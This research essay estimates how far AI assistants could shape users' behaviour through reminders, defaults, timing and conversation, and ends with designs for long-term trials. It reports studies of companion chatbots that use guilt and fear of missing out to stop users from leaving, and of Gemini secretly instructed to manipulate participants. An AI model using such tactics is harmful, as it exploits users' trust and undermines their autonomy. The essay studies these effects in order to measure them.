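ChatGPT already offers several functions of this kind. In June 2026, OpenAI announced the end of Pulse, a feature that produced personalized daily summaries, and pointed users to scheduled tasks instead. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse* says these can provide a daily briefing "based on your interests and past chats". Tarre's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT scheduled tasks with new hub* (2026) reports that users can also set up one-off tasks, recurring tasks and monitoring tasks, which notify them only when there is something to report. Engadget's *ChatGPT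 now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026) adds that monitoring tasks can search the web or the user's connected apps.

A reminder that the user sets for Friday at nine is much like an alarm, but in a daily briefing the software chooses what to mention and what to leave out.

| What an assistant can do | Likely effect on its influence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the moment | Raises it, at least for quick actions | An experiment on people leaving a chat, which didn't vary the moment |
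| Adapt the wording | Raises it slightly | Trials with modest gains |
| Answer objections | Raises it on some topics | Nine experiments comparing a chatbot with static cards |
| Act in many areas of life | Raises the total, but distrust may spread from one area to others | Mostly indirect |
| Leave out a reminder | Raises it among users who no longer rely on their own memory | Laboratory experiments with students |
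| Make the choice itself | Raises it, unless the user checks the choice | Simulated shopping by software |

### Messages to people who are leaving

An assistant can send a message just as its user is about to do something. Some evidence comes from AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six companion apps, using a language model to write the user's side. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure to keep the user talking, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something, with rates ranging from 13.5% to 59%. The sixth app, which focuses on wellness, produced no such replies, so companies can evidently build companions that don't use this pressure.

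The researchers then tested whether these replies keep people chatting. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. Those who received a neutral farewell stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. Those who were told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages, and those who received a needy plea not to leave stayed for 42 seconds.

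Few people who wrote again after a manipulative reply seem to have changed their minds about leaving. The researchers read 250 of these conversations, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to go. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra messages, but enjoyment didn't. In another experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that uses them to hold people's attention briefly could lose customers.

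The experiment varied the wording of the reply but not its timing, so it can't show how much timing contributed. It also measured a very easy action, since keeping someone in a chat for another minute takes less influence than getting them to a clinic.

### A conversation compared with a card

In the reminder model, a message raises only π, the chance that the action comes to mind. An assistant that answers objections could also raise w, the share of people willing to act. For example, it could find a closer clinic for a user who says the flu shot is too far away. Reminder trials may therefore underestimate an assistant's influence on people who remember but hesitate.

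*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), measured how much conversation adds to written arguments. Its nine experiments covered public policy, finance and health and included 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the finance experiments, for instance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one.

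About a third of the participants then read cards that favored one side. The others discussed the topic with an AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, for at least five exchanges. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to argue for one side. For half of these participants, they also told it to use manipulative tactics, and for the other half, they told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

Afterward, participants gave their view again and made two decisions they believed were real. One required no money, and the other could cost them part of their bonus.

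| Topic | Decision without money | Decision with money |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Sign a petition: more did so after the chat | Donate to a campaign group: no detectable difference |
| Finance | Consult a financial adviser: no detectable difference | Invest the bonus: more did so after the chat |
| Health | Consult a health adviser: no detectable difference | Give up part of the bonus for a supplement: no detectable difference |

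The conversation led more people to act in two of the six comparisons. The health result may be partly due to the health cards it was compared with, which were unusually persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues presented them as reviews from focus groups. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less helpful on health than on the other topics.

People in India often responded differently from people in Britain and the United States. But the tests between countries compared how often people acted or changed their views, not how much the conversation added to the effect of the cards, so they don't show that the AI had more influence in one country than in another.

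The study used invented funds, supplements and campaign groups, so it is better evidence about unfamiliar choices than about established habits. It also tested arguments, but an assistant's reminders and defaults can influence behavior without them.

### Propensity and efficacy

A system's propensity is how often it tries to influence people in a given way. Its efficacy is how much their beliefs or behavior change as a result. Google DeepMind's *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes efficacy as "whether the AI successfully changes minds".

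In the policy experiments, Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to check every reply for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they didn't. Yet the two groups of participants were about equally likely to change their views or sign the petition, with no detectable gain from the more frequent manipulation.

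Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change, while disparaging other people correlated with more. These correlations don't show what caused the difference. For example, guilt may have come up mostly in conversations where the participant was already resisting.

The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so this finding may not extend to the other topics. The instructions to manipulate did strengthen more people's existing views in finance and reverse more people's views in health.

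The number of times an assistant tries to influence decisions can be a poor measure of its total influence. Suppose it sends 100 reminders that each raise the chance of an action by 1 percentage point, and preselects four options that each raise the chance of a choice by 25 points. Together, the 100 reminders change one decision on average, and so do the four preselected options, even though there are 25 times as many reminders.

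### Taking a chatbot's advice

People who ask an assistant for help are already open to its suggestions. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute with 2,302 British adults. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a health, career or relationship issue with the AI model GPT-4o, while a control group talked with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed an issue said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

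The 75.6% includes people who would have done the same thing anyway. Even the 16-point gap is hard to interpret, because the two groups received advice about different things. Measuring influence would have required comparing how often people in each group took the same action, such as seeing a doctor.

People in the trial were willing to act on advice about serious matters, at least by their own account. When an automated rating classed the advice as high-stakes, more than 60% still said they had followed it. Their lasting well-being was no better than that of the people who had talked about hobbies.

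Giving the model personal information about participants raised the share who said they followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%, a modest gain like those from targeting flu-shot messages. Telling the model to make its advice more actionable had no detectable effect. Participants had only one conversation, so the trial didn't measure how much an assistant could add by repeating the advice, putting it in the user's calendar and sending a reminder.

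Repeated contact may matter more than personalization. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationships with an AI model on five consecutive days. Some versions of the model used a survey or earlier conversations to personalize their replies. How competent, useful and close people found the AI changed mainly with repeated use, whether or not it was personalized. However, the study had no comparison group of people who didn't talk to an AI.

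If trust grows with use, a user who values an assistant's reminders may also accept its choice of supplier. A dentist's reminder letter doesn't carry that influence into other areas of life. But success in one area doesn't automatically carry over to another, as the DeepMind results for finance and health show. So an estimate from one area can't simply be multiplied by the number of areas where an assistant is active.

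### Reminders that never come

Reminder trials usually add a message for people who otherwise rely on their own memory, but an assistant's users may have stopped relying on theirs. Someone who has asked an assistant to track a tax deadline may no longer think about it, and then has little to fall back on if the reminder doesn't come. Psychologists call this use of external reminders intention offloading.

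*Let it go* (Dupre and Ball, 2026) tested what happens when expected reminders fail to appear. 320 students judged whether strings of letters were words. They also memorized pairs of words, and whenever one word of a pair appeared, they were to press a key and type the other. In the first session, two groups got on-screen reminders of the pairs, and a third group got none.

Before the second session, the researchers told one reminder group that reminders would certainly appear again and told the other that there was a 50% chance. They then withheld the reminders from about half of each group. The table shows the share of words to which students responded correctly.

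| What students expected | Reminders appeared | No reminders appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Certain reminders | 76% | 15% |
| A 50% chance of reminders | 75% | 21% |
| No reminders | – | 24% and 29% (two groups) |

Students who got reminders scored 47 percentage points higher than the better of the two groups that relied on memory throughout. They scored 61 points higher than students who were promised a reminder but didn't get one, so those students did 14 points worse than the better memory group, which had been promised nothing. Dupre and Ball call this extra loss suggestive because the statistical evidence for it is weak. It would also be smaller if measured against the other memory group, which scored 24%.

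The students' thoughts are stronger evidence that they were relying on the reminders to remember for them. The researchers interrupted them several times during the waiting period to ask what they were thinking about. Students who were certain they would get reminders were thinking about the word pairs roughly 15% of the time, compared with roughly 40% for those who expected none.

The reminder model can show why this matters. Let π_h be the chance that a willing person remembers after handing the task over and getting no reminder. If a reminder always works, then

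loss from omitting a reminder = (1 − π_h) × w.

In the pharmacy trial, w was about 6.1%, and an estimated 83% of willing people would have remembered on their own, so reminders raised the vaccination rate by about 1 percentage point. If handing over the task cut this 83% roughly in half, as it did the students' score (from 29% to 15%), π_h would be about 43%, and omitting the reminder would lower the vaccination rate by about 3.5 points. This is only an illustration, because the students had to remember arbitrary words in a short laboratory session, whereas people see many other prompts to get vaccinated.

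Reminders may most affect people who already find it hard to remember. Gilbert (2015), in *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment*, found that people were more likely to set reminders when they had more to remember, when they faced interruptions and when they were older. Most experiments assign reminders instead of letting people choose them, as Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2023) note in *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*. The students' results may therefore not apply to users who choose what an assistant remembers for them.

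An omission probably has the largest effect when the assistant has been reliable. Students who expected reminders to come only half the time thought about the task more often than students who were certain they would get them. A user who notices that the assistant has missed something may likewise start keeping a separate list.

A missing reminder is hard to notice. When a monitoring task is set to notify the user only of changes, no notification may mean that nothing has changed, that the check failed, or that the software filtered out the change.

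### When software makes the choice

Users can hand over an action as well as the job of remembering it. Silva, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *Between Alarms and Scheduling*, asked 152 students to email a researcher two days later at 7 p.m. Some relied on memory, some set a reminder and some scheduled the email in advance. Both the reminder and the scheduled email worked better than memory alone. Students with a reminder still had to write and send the email, but scheduling made sending the default, so the email went out even if the student did nothing more.

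When an assistant fills a shopping cart, the user's default is whatever the assistant proposes, or whatever it buys if it doesn't ask for confirmation. The websites it uses also have defaults, and experiments suggest that such software often keeps them.

*Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI decision models, which choose among listed options without writing any text. Each model completed 600 shopping trips in a simulated grocery store, picking one of two products in each of six categories. When the store preselected a product, the models bought it in 97.5% to 99.9% of cases. When a product was labeled as having the highest customer satisfaction, they bought it in 75% to 96% of cases.

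Without a preselected product or a label, the models bought the target product in 47% to 49% of cases. They may still have had favorites, because each product was the target in half of the trips, and the figure would be close to 50% even if a model always picked the same product. But when a product was preselected, the models almost always bought it, regardless of any favorites they had.

These models appeal to developers because they are fast and cheap. On average, a trip took 5.8 seconds and cost about a tenth of a cent.

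Language models that reason before acting are somewhat less likely to keep a default. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* reports a similar experiment with 3,600 shopping agents built on six such models. The agents kept the preselected product about 92% of the time without reasoning and 86% with extensive reasoning. The effect varied widely between models. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, extensive reasoning reduced the share from 84% to 48%, which is about what chance would produce. However, extensive reasoning made the agents slightly more likely to follow a label about customer satisfaction.

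AI agents may be easier to influence than the people they shop for. The agents in that experiment responded more strongly to both nudges than the human shoppers in the original study. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap in more than 80,000 trials with 17 models. Product ratings, prices, persuasive labels and page order each shifted the choices of 30 human participants by 4 to 10 percentage points, while some of the shifts in the models' choices exceeded 90 points. A user may want an agent to respond strongly to price, but the order in which it opens two pages shouldn't determine what it buys.

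A website's default can therefore influence a user who never sees it. Suppose it raises the chance that an assistant proposes a certain product from 48% to 98%, a gain of 50 points. If the user accepts 90% of the assistant's proposals and otherwise takes the only alternative, the share who end up with that product rises from

0.48 × 0.9 + 0.52 × 0.1 = 48.4% to 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 88.4%.

The website's influence on the user is then 40 percentage points. It is the full 50 if the assistant buys without asking, and zero if the user ignores the proposal and compares the products.

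Clear instructions might also weaken a website's influence. In the main experiments by Cherep and colleagues, the user stated no preferences, so the agents could choose on any basis. A user who asks for the cheapest recycled paper gives the assistant a reason to reject a more expensive brand that the store has preselected.

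## Lower and upper limits on an assistant's influence

An AI assistant differs from a letter or an enrollment form in ways that could make its influence larger or smaller, so the trials can provide lower and upper limits on that influence but not a single figure. The lower limit comes from effects shown in large trials. If a plain text message raises booster vaccinations by 1 percentage point, an assistant that sends the same text to similar people should do about as well. The upper limit comes from how each channel works. For a reminder, it depends on how many people want to act but wouldn't do so unprompted.

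Both limits describe how much an assistant could influence behavior if someone set it up to do so. An assistant that sends badly timed reminders, or none, can have less influence than the lower limit.

### A range instead of a single figure

The economist Charles Manski argues in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025) that a randomized trial is good evidence about the people in it but has no built-in advantage for predicting how other people will respond. For those other people, researchers can work out the range of effects that fits both the data and the assumptions they are willing to defend.

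Suppose 40% of an assistant's users join a trial, and a reminder raises the share of them who act by 5 percentage points. Nobody has tested the reminder on the other 60%. If e is the unknown effect on those users, then

effect across all users = 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × e.

Without further assumptions, e could be anything from −100 to 100 points. Each row of the table adds one piece of information or one assumption to the rows above it.

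| What researchers know or assume | Possible effect across all users |
|---|---|
| The trial result only | −58 to 62 pp |
| The reminder never stops anyone from acting | 2 to 62 pp |
| Half of the untested users act without it | 2 to 32 pp |
| It can only move untested users who intend to act but would fail to, and they are 20% of the group | 2 to 14 pp |
| Untested users respond just like those in the trial | 5 pp |

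The last row gives a single number, but its assumption is hard to defend because people who join a trial are often keener than people who don't. Stronger assumptions produce more precise conclusions that deserve less trust, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

Manski applies the same method to drug doses that no trial has tested, assuming that a higher dose never works less well for a patient than a lower one. In the pharmacy megastudy, the vaccination rate was 6.1% with two texts and 5.1% with none. If extra texts never put anyone off, one text would produce a rate between those two figures and ten texts would produce at least 6.1%, though the trial sets no upper limit for ten. The assumption is less plausible for reminders than for drugs, because people get used to reminders and can switch them off. Manski's analysis allows both benefits and side effects to grow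 with the dose, and the obvious side effect of a reminder is unsubscribing.

Short trials also don't measure long-term effects. Obradovic (2025) bounds these effects using assumptions about how short-term outcomes lead to later ones. Applied to Head Start, an American preschool program, the method suggests lasting effects on education, employment and crime, though smaller than earlier sibling comparisons had found.

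### How many people an average can hide

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) shows that opposite effects on different people can cancel out, so even a precise average effect from trials gives little information about how many people a change affects. The average therefore doesn't work as one of the limits.

Kallus derives limits on the share of people whom a change stops from acting. Such a person would act without the change and doesn't act with it. So if researchers know only the overall rates, the share can't exceed the smaller of these two:

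- the share of people who act without the change
- the share of people who don't act with it

In the HIV-test trial, 38.0% of patients accepted the test when they had to ask for it, and 34.1% refused when they had to decline it. Up to 34.1% might have refused only because staff presumed they would agree. At that maximum, the opt-out sentence led 62.0% of patients to accept a test they would otherwise have gone without, rather than 27.9%, and changed the decisions of 96.1%. That is far-fetched, but the acceptance rates alone can't rule it out. Kallus shows that data on people's characteristics narrow the range of possible effects.

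Within a trial, then, the share of people whom the treatment moved toward acting is at least as large as the average gain. An assistant's future influence could be smaller or larger than that average. The same kind of prompt may do worse elsewhere, as planning prompts did at the gym. But an assistant that learns whom a message puts off can exceed the average by not sending it to those people.

### People who intend to act but don't

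A reminder brings an intention back to mind, so its ceiling is the share of people who intend to act and would otherwise fail to. Let I be the share who intend to act, B the share who act without a reminder, and U the share who act although they hadn't intended to. Then B − U is the share who carried out an intention, and

ceiling = I − (B − U) = I − B + U.

If 70% of people intend to do something and 50% do it, reminders can add at most 20 percentage points, provided everyone who did it had intended to. If instead 10% of people did it without intending to, only 40% carried out an intention, and the maximum rises to 30 points. The pharmacy texts added about 1 point.

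Real figures for exercise are close to those in this example. In *From Intention to Enactment*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,670 students at ten Chinese universities. Of these students, 67.0% intended to exercise regularly, and about two weeks later 51.5% said they were doing so. The share who intended to exercise but didn't was 23.8%. This is larger than the 15.5-point difference between the two figures because 8.3% of the students exercised without having intended to.

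Flu vaccination looks similar. Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Factors associated with the transformation of intention into action in influenza vaccination*, asked 547 staff at a hospital in Chengdu about their intentions and their shots in the previous season. Because one survey covered both, hindsight may have colored some answers. A Finnish survey, *Factors associated with parental intention to vaccinate their child against influenza*, followed children for nine months. It reports that 3.0% of children were vaccinated when the parent hadn't intended it and 16.3% when the parent was unsure. If those two groups made up the remaining 36% of children, between 1.1% and 5.9% of all children got a shot that no parent had planned, which puts the ceiling between 14 and 19 points. (Only 13% of the parents responded, even after a reminder letter.)

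*Reasons for Receiving or Not Receiving Bivalent COVID-19 Booster Vaccinations Among Adults* (Sinclair, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) is the most useful comparison because it covers the same booster and month as the pharmacy megastudy. The participants were vaccinated Americans who hadn't had the booster. In early November 2022, they read about who could get it and said whether they planned to. A month later, 624 of them answered again. Of the 427 who had planned to get the booster, 122 had done so, as had 9 of the 197 who hadn't planned to.

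| Survey and action | Intended | Acted | Intended but didn't act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues: regular exercise | 67.0% | 51.5% | 23.8% |
| Tang and colleagues: flu shot, hospital staff | 57.8% | 45.9% | 17.6% |
| Finnish survey: flu shot, children | 64.0% | 50.8% | 14% to 19% |
| Sinclair and colleagues: COVID-19 booster | 68.4% | 21.0% | 48.9% |

By this measure, reminders could have raised booster uptake by almost 49 points, yet the pharmacy's texts raised it by 1.05. Part of the difference comes from the samples. People who answer online surveys for money aren't typical pharmacy customers, and they may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Timing also matters, because 252 of the 305 people who had planned to get the booster and hadn't still intended to, so a reminder would have brought some of those shots forward without increasing the total.

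Among those still without the booster, 35.6% said they had been too busy, 22.7% said they had forgotten, and 22.7% said they worried about side effects. If 22.7% of the 305 had forgotten, that is 69 people, or 11% of the sample. For a message that only reminds, 11 points is probably a more realistic upper limit, although a well-timed one might also help some of the people who were too busy.

*The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) gives a longer list of obstacles to acting on an intention, including missed opportunities, last-minute second thoughts and competing goals. It cites an experiment in which 8% of healthy young people forgot an intended action after five seconds, and 24% did when their attention was divided. But a reminder does little for someone who remembers and has changed their mind. In Chengdu, 61% of the staff who knew about the hospital's free or convenient vaccination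 service had been vaccinated, compared with 18% of those who didn't, so some staff may have needed information more than a reminder.

Studies often report the gap between intention and action as a share of the people who intended to act, which can make reminders look more promising than they are. In *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a study of swine flu vaccination in Hong Kong, 67 of 896 people said they were likely to get the vaccine, and only 4 of those 67 did. The 63 who didn't were 94% of the intenders but only 7% of the sample, so perfect reminders would have raised the vaccination rate by at most 7 percentage points.

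People's stated intentions don't set a hard limit either. *The Dynamic Relationship between the Intention and Final Decision* followed students and staff at the University of Liège in Belgium and found that 72.7% of the 88 who were hesitant about a COVID-19 booster later got it. A well-timed reminder might therefore lead some hesitant people whom the formula leaves out to act. The upper limit is also higher for users who rely on an assistant to remember things, because fewer of them would act without a reminder.

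Planning prompts have a smaller maximum effect than reminders because they can't do much for people who already have a plan. Han and colleagues found that students who had decided when, where and how they would exercise were more likely to follow through. This is a correlation. Students with firm plans may have been more determined, although the analysis controlled for how strongly they said they intended to exercise.

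### People who keep whatever is preselected

A default can influence people who have no intention to act. The upper limit on its effect is the share of people who wouldn't make an active choice and so end up with whatever is preselected. Goldin and Reck (2018) show in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* how to estimate that share even though each person faces only one default. In their example, 40% of customers let a company use their data when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out.

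Assume that chance decides which customers get which policy, and that nobody rejects an option because it is the default. Then the 40% who opted in would have agreed under either policy, and the 35% who opted out would have refused under either. The remaining 25% follow the default. In general,

share who follow the default = rate under opt-out − rate under opt-in.

For the HIV test, that share is 27.9%. The gain over simply asking people is smaller, because some of those who follow the default would have said yes if asked. If q is the share who follow the default and p is the share of them who would say yes, then

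gain over an active choice = q × (1 − p).

Acceptance of the test was 14.6 percentage points higher with the opt-out sentence than with an active choice, so p, the share of patients whom the default decided for who would have accepted if staff had asked them, was about 48%.

Passive behavior was much more common in a study of Danish pensions. *Active vs. Passive Decisions and Crowdout in Retirement Savings Accounts* (Chetty, Friedman and colleagues, 2012) used 41 million observations from tax records to follow people who moved to employers that paid more into their pensions. These employees could have canceled out the difference by saving less themselves, but most changed nothing. For each extra krone the employer paid in, total saving rose by about 0.8 krone, and the change lasted at least ten years. The effect was just as large among people who had moved because of a mass layoff, so it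 is unlikely that the result came from keen savers choosing generous employers.

Chetty and colleagues estimate that at least 85% of people respond passively to such automatic contributions. Even when the government cut the subsidy for one type of pension account for top earners in 1999, 81% of those who had been paying into it continued as before. The active minority tended to be older, wealthier or to have some training in economics.

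Fewer than 85% of an assistant's users are likely to accept whatever it preselects. The Danish employees could offset the contributions but couldn't refuse them or easily withdraw the money. American employees could take theirs out easily, and withdrawals erased more than half of automatic enrollment's remaining effect. People also react when a default costs them enough, as most employees did when their employer set the contribution rate at 12%.

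The search engine experiment shows how a default's effect can exceed the ceiling. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users never reconsider their search engine, yet their model predicts that making Bing the default everywhere would reduce Google's market share by 39 percentage points. The difference comes from people who reconsider after using Bing and find that they like it. Goldin and Reck's method assumes that a default doesn't change what people prefer, so its ceiling, the share who never choose, is too low for products that people have to try before they can judge them.

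### Do trials make assistants look too strong or too weak?

Trials may overstate what an assistant could do for three main reasons, each of which depends on an assumption. Publication bias matters only if the forecast relies on published averages, substitution matters only if the outcome is total behavior, and fading matters mainly if the assistant keeps repeating similar prompts.

The argument for a larger influence is that most trials sent everyone the same message once or twice, whereas an assistant could tailor its messages to each user. This assumes that the assistant can learn which message suits whom, which requires feedback. An assistant can check whether an order it placed went through, but it may never receive data on whether the user went for a run.

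Researchers also mostly tested actions that recipients would probably approve of, such as getting vaccinated or saving money, whereas a company might use an assistant to increase its own sales. How well these trials predict that influence depends on whether the assistant uses reminders or defaults. An unwelcome aim should weaken a reminder, but it won't necessarily weaken a default if the user doesn't notice that the default benefits the company.

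An assistant's reminders would have to be twenty times as effective as those in trials to reach the ceiling of 20 points rather than 1. Personalization has produced nothing close to that improvement. A better reason to expect more than 1 point is that an assistant can remind people of tasks they set themselves. The effect of defaults is uncertain mainly because it depends on how much people care about the decision and whether they would have chosen the default option anyway.

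### Two acts per user, two million in total

Suppose an assistant sends each user 200 reminders a year, and each raises the chance that the user acts by 1 percentage point. Then

200 × 0.01 = 2 changed acts per user per year.

If a user would complete 100 of 200 tasks without reminders and 102 with them, few people would notice the difference. Across a million such users, the reminders would lead to two million more completed tasks.

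An average of two extra tasks per user in a year can come from small changes in many users or large changes in a few. If every reminder has the same small chance of changing what any user does, about 87% of users complete at least one task that they otherwise wouldn't have. If the reminders affect only the most forgetful tenth of users, those users complete 20 extra tasks each. Two extra tasks make little difference to one person, but 20 might include important ones, such as filing a tax form or getting a flu shot.

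The effect of two million acts on society depends on whether they push the same outcome in the same direction. Reminders about dentists, library books and birthdays affect separate outcomes, but prompts to vote can all affect the same election. If an assistant put the Pennsylvania planning questions to 500,000 supporters of one candidate, with the same 0.9-point effect, that candidate would gain 4,500 votes. That would change the result if the candidate would otherwise have lost by fewer votes than that, even though no individual supporter became much more likely to vote. If the assistant asked an equal number of supporters on each side, the gains would roughly cancel.

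The example also includes one default, the preselected supplier for a monthly order of printer paper. Trials of defaults have found gains over a neutral question ranging from 3 points, for organ donation in an online experiment, to about 37 points, for Bing after a paid two-day switch. The table applies these figures to the paper order and assumes that users who accept the supplier keep it all year. Reminder effects range from 0.05 points for the bank's emails to 1.05 points for the pharmacy's texts.

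| In one year | Changed acts per user | Across a million users |
|---|---|---|
| 200 reminders | 0.1 to 2.1 | 100,000 to 2.1 million |
| One default for a monthly order | 0.36 to 4.4 | 360,000 to 4.4 million |

The range for the default is about four million orders wide, twice as wide as the range for all 200 reminders together. The single choice of a default could therefore matter more than all of a year's reminders, or less than a fifth as much. The orders may also all go to one company, unlike the reminders' effects.

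### The limits for each channel

The lower limits listed below are gains measured in trials, and they apply only to people and actions like those studied. Each upper limit depends mostly on the assumption listed beside it.

| Channel | Floor | Ceiling | Decisive assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 0.05 pp for bank emails; 1.05 pp for pharmacy texts, or under 0.4 pp if many patients only switched pharmacies | People who intend to act and would fail to: 14 to 49 pp in the surveys with full figures, or about 11 pp for the booster if only forgetting counts | Reminders work only on intentions that people already have |
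| Planning prompt | Zero for gym visits; 0.9 pp for voters assigned to a planning call | People who intend to act, would fail to and have no plan: lower than for reminders | People who already have a plan gain nothing from another |
| Default | 3 pp over a neutral question for organ donation; 14.6 pp over an active choice for the HIV test | People who keep whatever is preselected: 28% for the HIV test, 34% for search engines, 85% for Danish pension contributions | Using the default doesn't change what people prefer |

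## How to test for influence that builds up over months

Trials of letters, forms and short chats leave wide uncertainty about how much an assistant could influence its users. To narrow it for a particular assistant, researchers have to randomize what the assistant does and follow its users for months. A one-session test can't show whether influence grows, fades or only changes the timing of an action by a week or so.

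Even a week can be too short. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) reports an 18-day field experiment on a chatbot platform in which some users got a chatbot with a "relational" persona. In the first six days, the persona raised the number of sessions by 3.4%. The increase was 25.4% in the next six days and 30.4% in the last six. Meanwhile, the increase in total time spent shrank from 9.3% to 2.6%. A six-day test would have missed most of the effect on sessions and overstated the effect on time. (The growth in sessions is only marginally significant, so some of it could be chance.)

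Online platforms have seen similar shifts. *Evaluating for the long term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought effects seldom change direction over time, but their size can change a lot. At Pinterest, notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. At the music service Pandora, the effects of changing the number of ads could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. When Facebook showed some users only relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first, but after a year they spent more time there than the control group.

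### Four groups of users

Suppose an assistant handles orders for office supplies, and suppliers A and B are about equally good. Researchers randomly assign each user to one of four groups for six months:

| Group | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| A arm | In randomly chosen weeks, offers a ready-made order from A |
| B arm | In randomly chosen weeks, offers a ready-made order from B |
| Neutral arm | In randomly chosen weeks, offers to place an order, with the suppliers in random order and none selected |
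| Holdout | Makes no offers, but records when it could have made one |

Users in the A and B arms get the same number of messages, so any difference between them must come from which supplier the assistant favors. Comparing the neutral arm with the holdout measures the effect of the offers themselves, such as leading people to buy more supplies. Comparing the A arm with the neutral arm measures the effect of favoring A instead of treating the suppliers evenly.

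The trial randomly assigns each user to a group once, then randomizes every week whether the user gets an offer. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial with this structure. BariFit was a 120-day program for people who had had weight-loss surgery. At the start, the researchers randomized how the program would set each person's daily step goals. They also randomized every morning whether to send a reminder to record food, and five times a day whether to suggest some activity.

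### Do the single effects add up to the total?

Having both levels lets researchers check whether the effects of single offers add up to the difference between the groups. Let p be the chance of an offer in a given week and b the immediate effect of an offer on the share of users who order from A that week. Let u be the share of A-arm users who order from A in weeks without an offer, and h the share of holdout users who do. Because the offers come at random, the average share in the A arm is u + p × b, so

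difference between the A arm and the holdout = p × b + (u − h).

The term p × b is what the single effects add up to, averaged over all weeks. The gap, u − h, is the change in what people do when the assistant isn't prompting them. The table shows three invented results for p = 0.5:

| What the offers do | Holdout | A arm, no offer | A arm, offer | Sum of single effects | Difference between groups |
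|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affect only the week they arrive | 20% | 20% | 30% | 5 pp | 5 pp |
| Also make A more popular in other weeks | 20% | 24% | 34% | 5 pp | 9 pp |
| Only move orders from other weeks | 20% | 15% | 25% | 5 pp | 0 pp |

A trial that randomized only the weekly offers would find the same 10-point effect in all three cases, so the holdout is needed to distinguish them.

When the effect of offers fades, b falls. If an offer adds 16 points in the first month and 4 in the last, with an average of 10, researchers who multiplied the first month's effect by the number of offers would predict a difference of 8 points between the groups, but the trial would find 5. Using the effects measured throughout the trial removes this 3-point gap between the prediction and the result. Any gap that remains must come from offers changing behavior in other weeks.

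If influence compounds, b should be larger for users who have already had many offers. The number of earlier offers is random, so researchers can fairly compare users who got many with users who got few. If b stays the same while u − h rises and then levels off, the effects have accumulated without compounding.

A gap of zero can also mean that two opposite effects cancelled out. An offer might make a user trust A more, but also leave them with enough paper for the next week. This substitution should be strongest soon after an offer, whereas the trust should last longer, so it helps to sort the weeks without offers by how recently the user got one.

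### Measuring a single prompt

A micro-randomized trial measures b. At set times, called decision points, the software randomizes whether to send a prompt. HeartSteps, the walking app, had 210 decision points per person. According to Qian and colleagues, the researchers originally planned to send an average of two suggestions a day. They raised the average to three because people in pilot tests missed about one a day when their phones were in a bag or coat pocket.

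People aren't always available for a prompt. HeartSteps sent nothing when a participant seemed to be driving, was already walking, or had switched the suggestions off. The trial therefore measures effects only at the remaining decision points.

The short-term outcome also needs a time window. The HeartSteps team counted steps over 30 minutes, because five minutes might not give people time to respond and an hour would add too much unrelated walking. *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* (Bell, Garnett and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the window can matter. It studied 349 users of Drink Less, a British app for cutting down on alcohol. Every evening at eight, the app had a 60% chance of sending a notification. People opened the app within an hour on 12.6% of evenings with a notification and 3.6% of evenings without one, a gain of 9.0 points. Over 24 hours, the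 figures were 34.7% and 28.0%, a gain of 6.7 points. So about a quarter of the extra people who opened the app in the first hour would have opened it later in the 24 hours anyway.

The standard method for estimating the effect is called weighted and centered least squares. For each person and decision point, let A be 1 if the software sent a prompt and 0 if it didn't, p the probability of sending one, and Y the outcome. Let I be 1 if the person was available and 0 otherwise. Z stands for information from before the decision point, such as recent steps. If p is constant, the method chooses the α and β that minimize

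the sum, over all people and decision points, of I × [Y − α × Z − β × (A − p)]².

The estimated effect is β, which is how much higher the outcome is with a prompt than without one. α × Z predicts the outcome from what was known beforehand. A better prediction makes the estimate more precise, but even a poor one doesn't bias it in a large trial, because the prompts are random. The weight I excludes the times when the person was unavailable. Subtracting p from A, called "centering", matters when p varies, for instance if an assistant prompts people more often when they seem free. The method then needs further weights too. The margin of error has to allow for one person's outcomes resembling each other.

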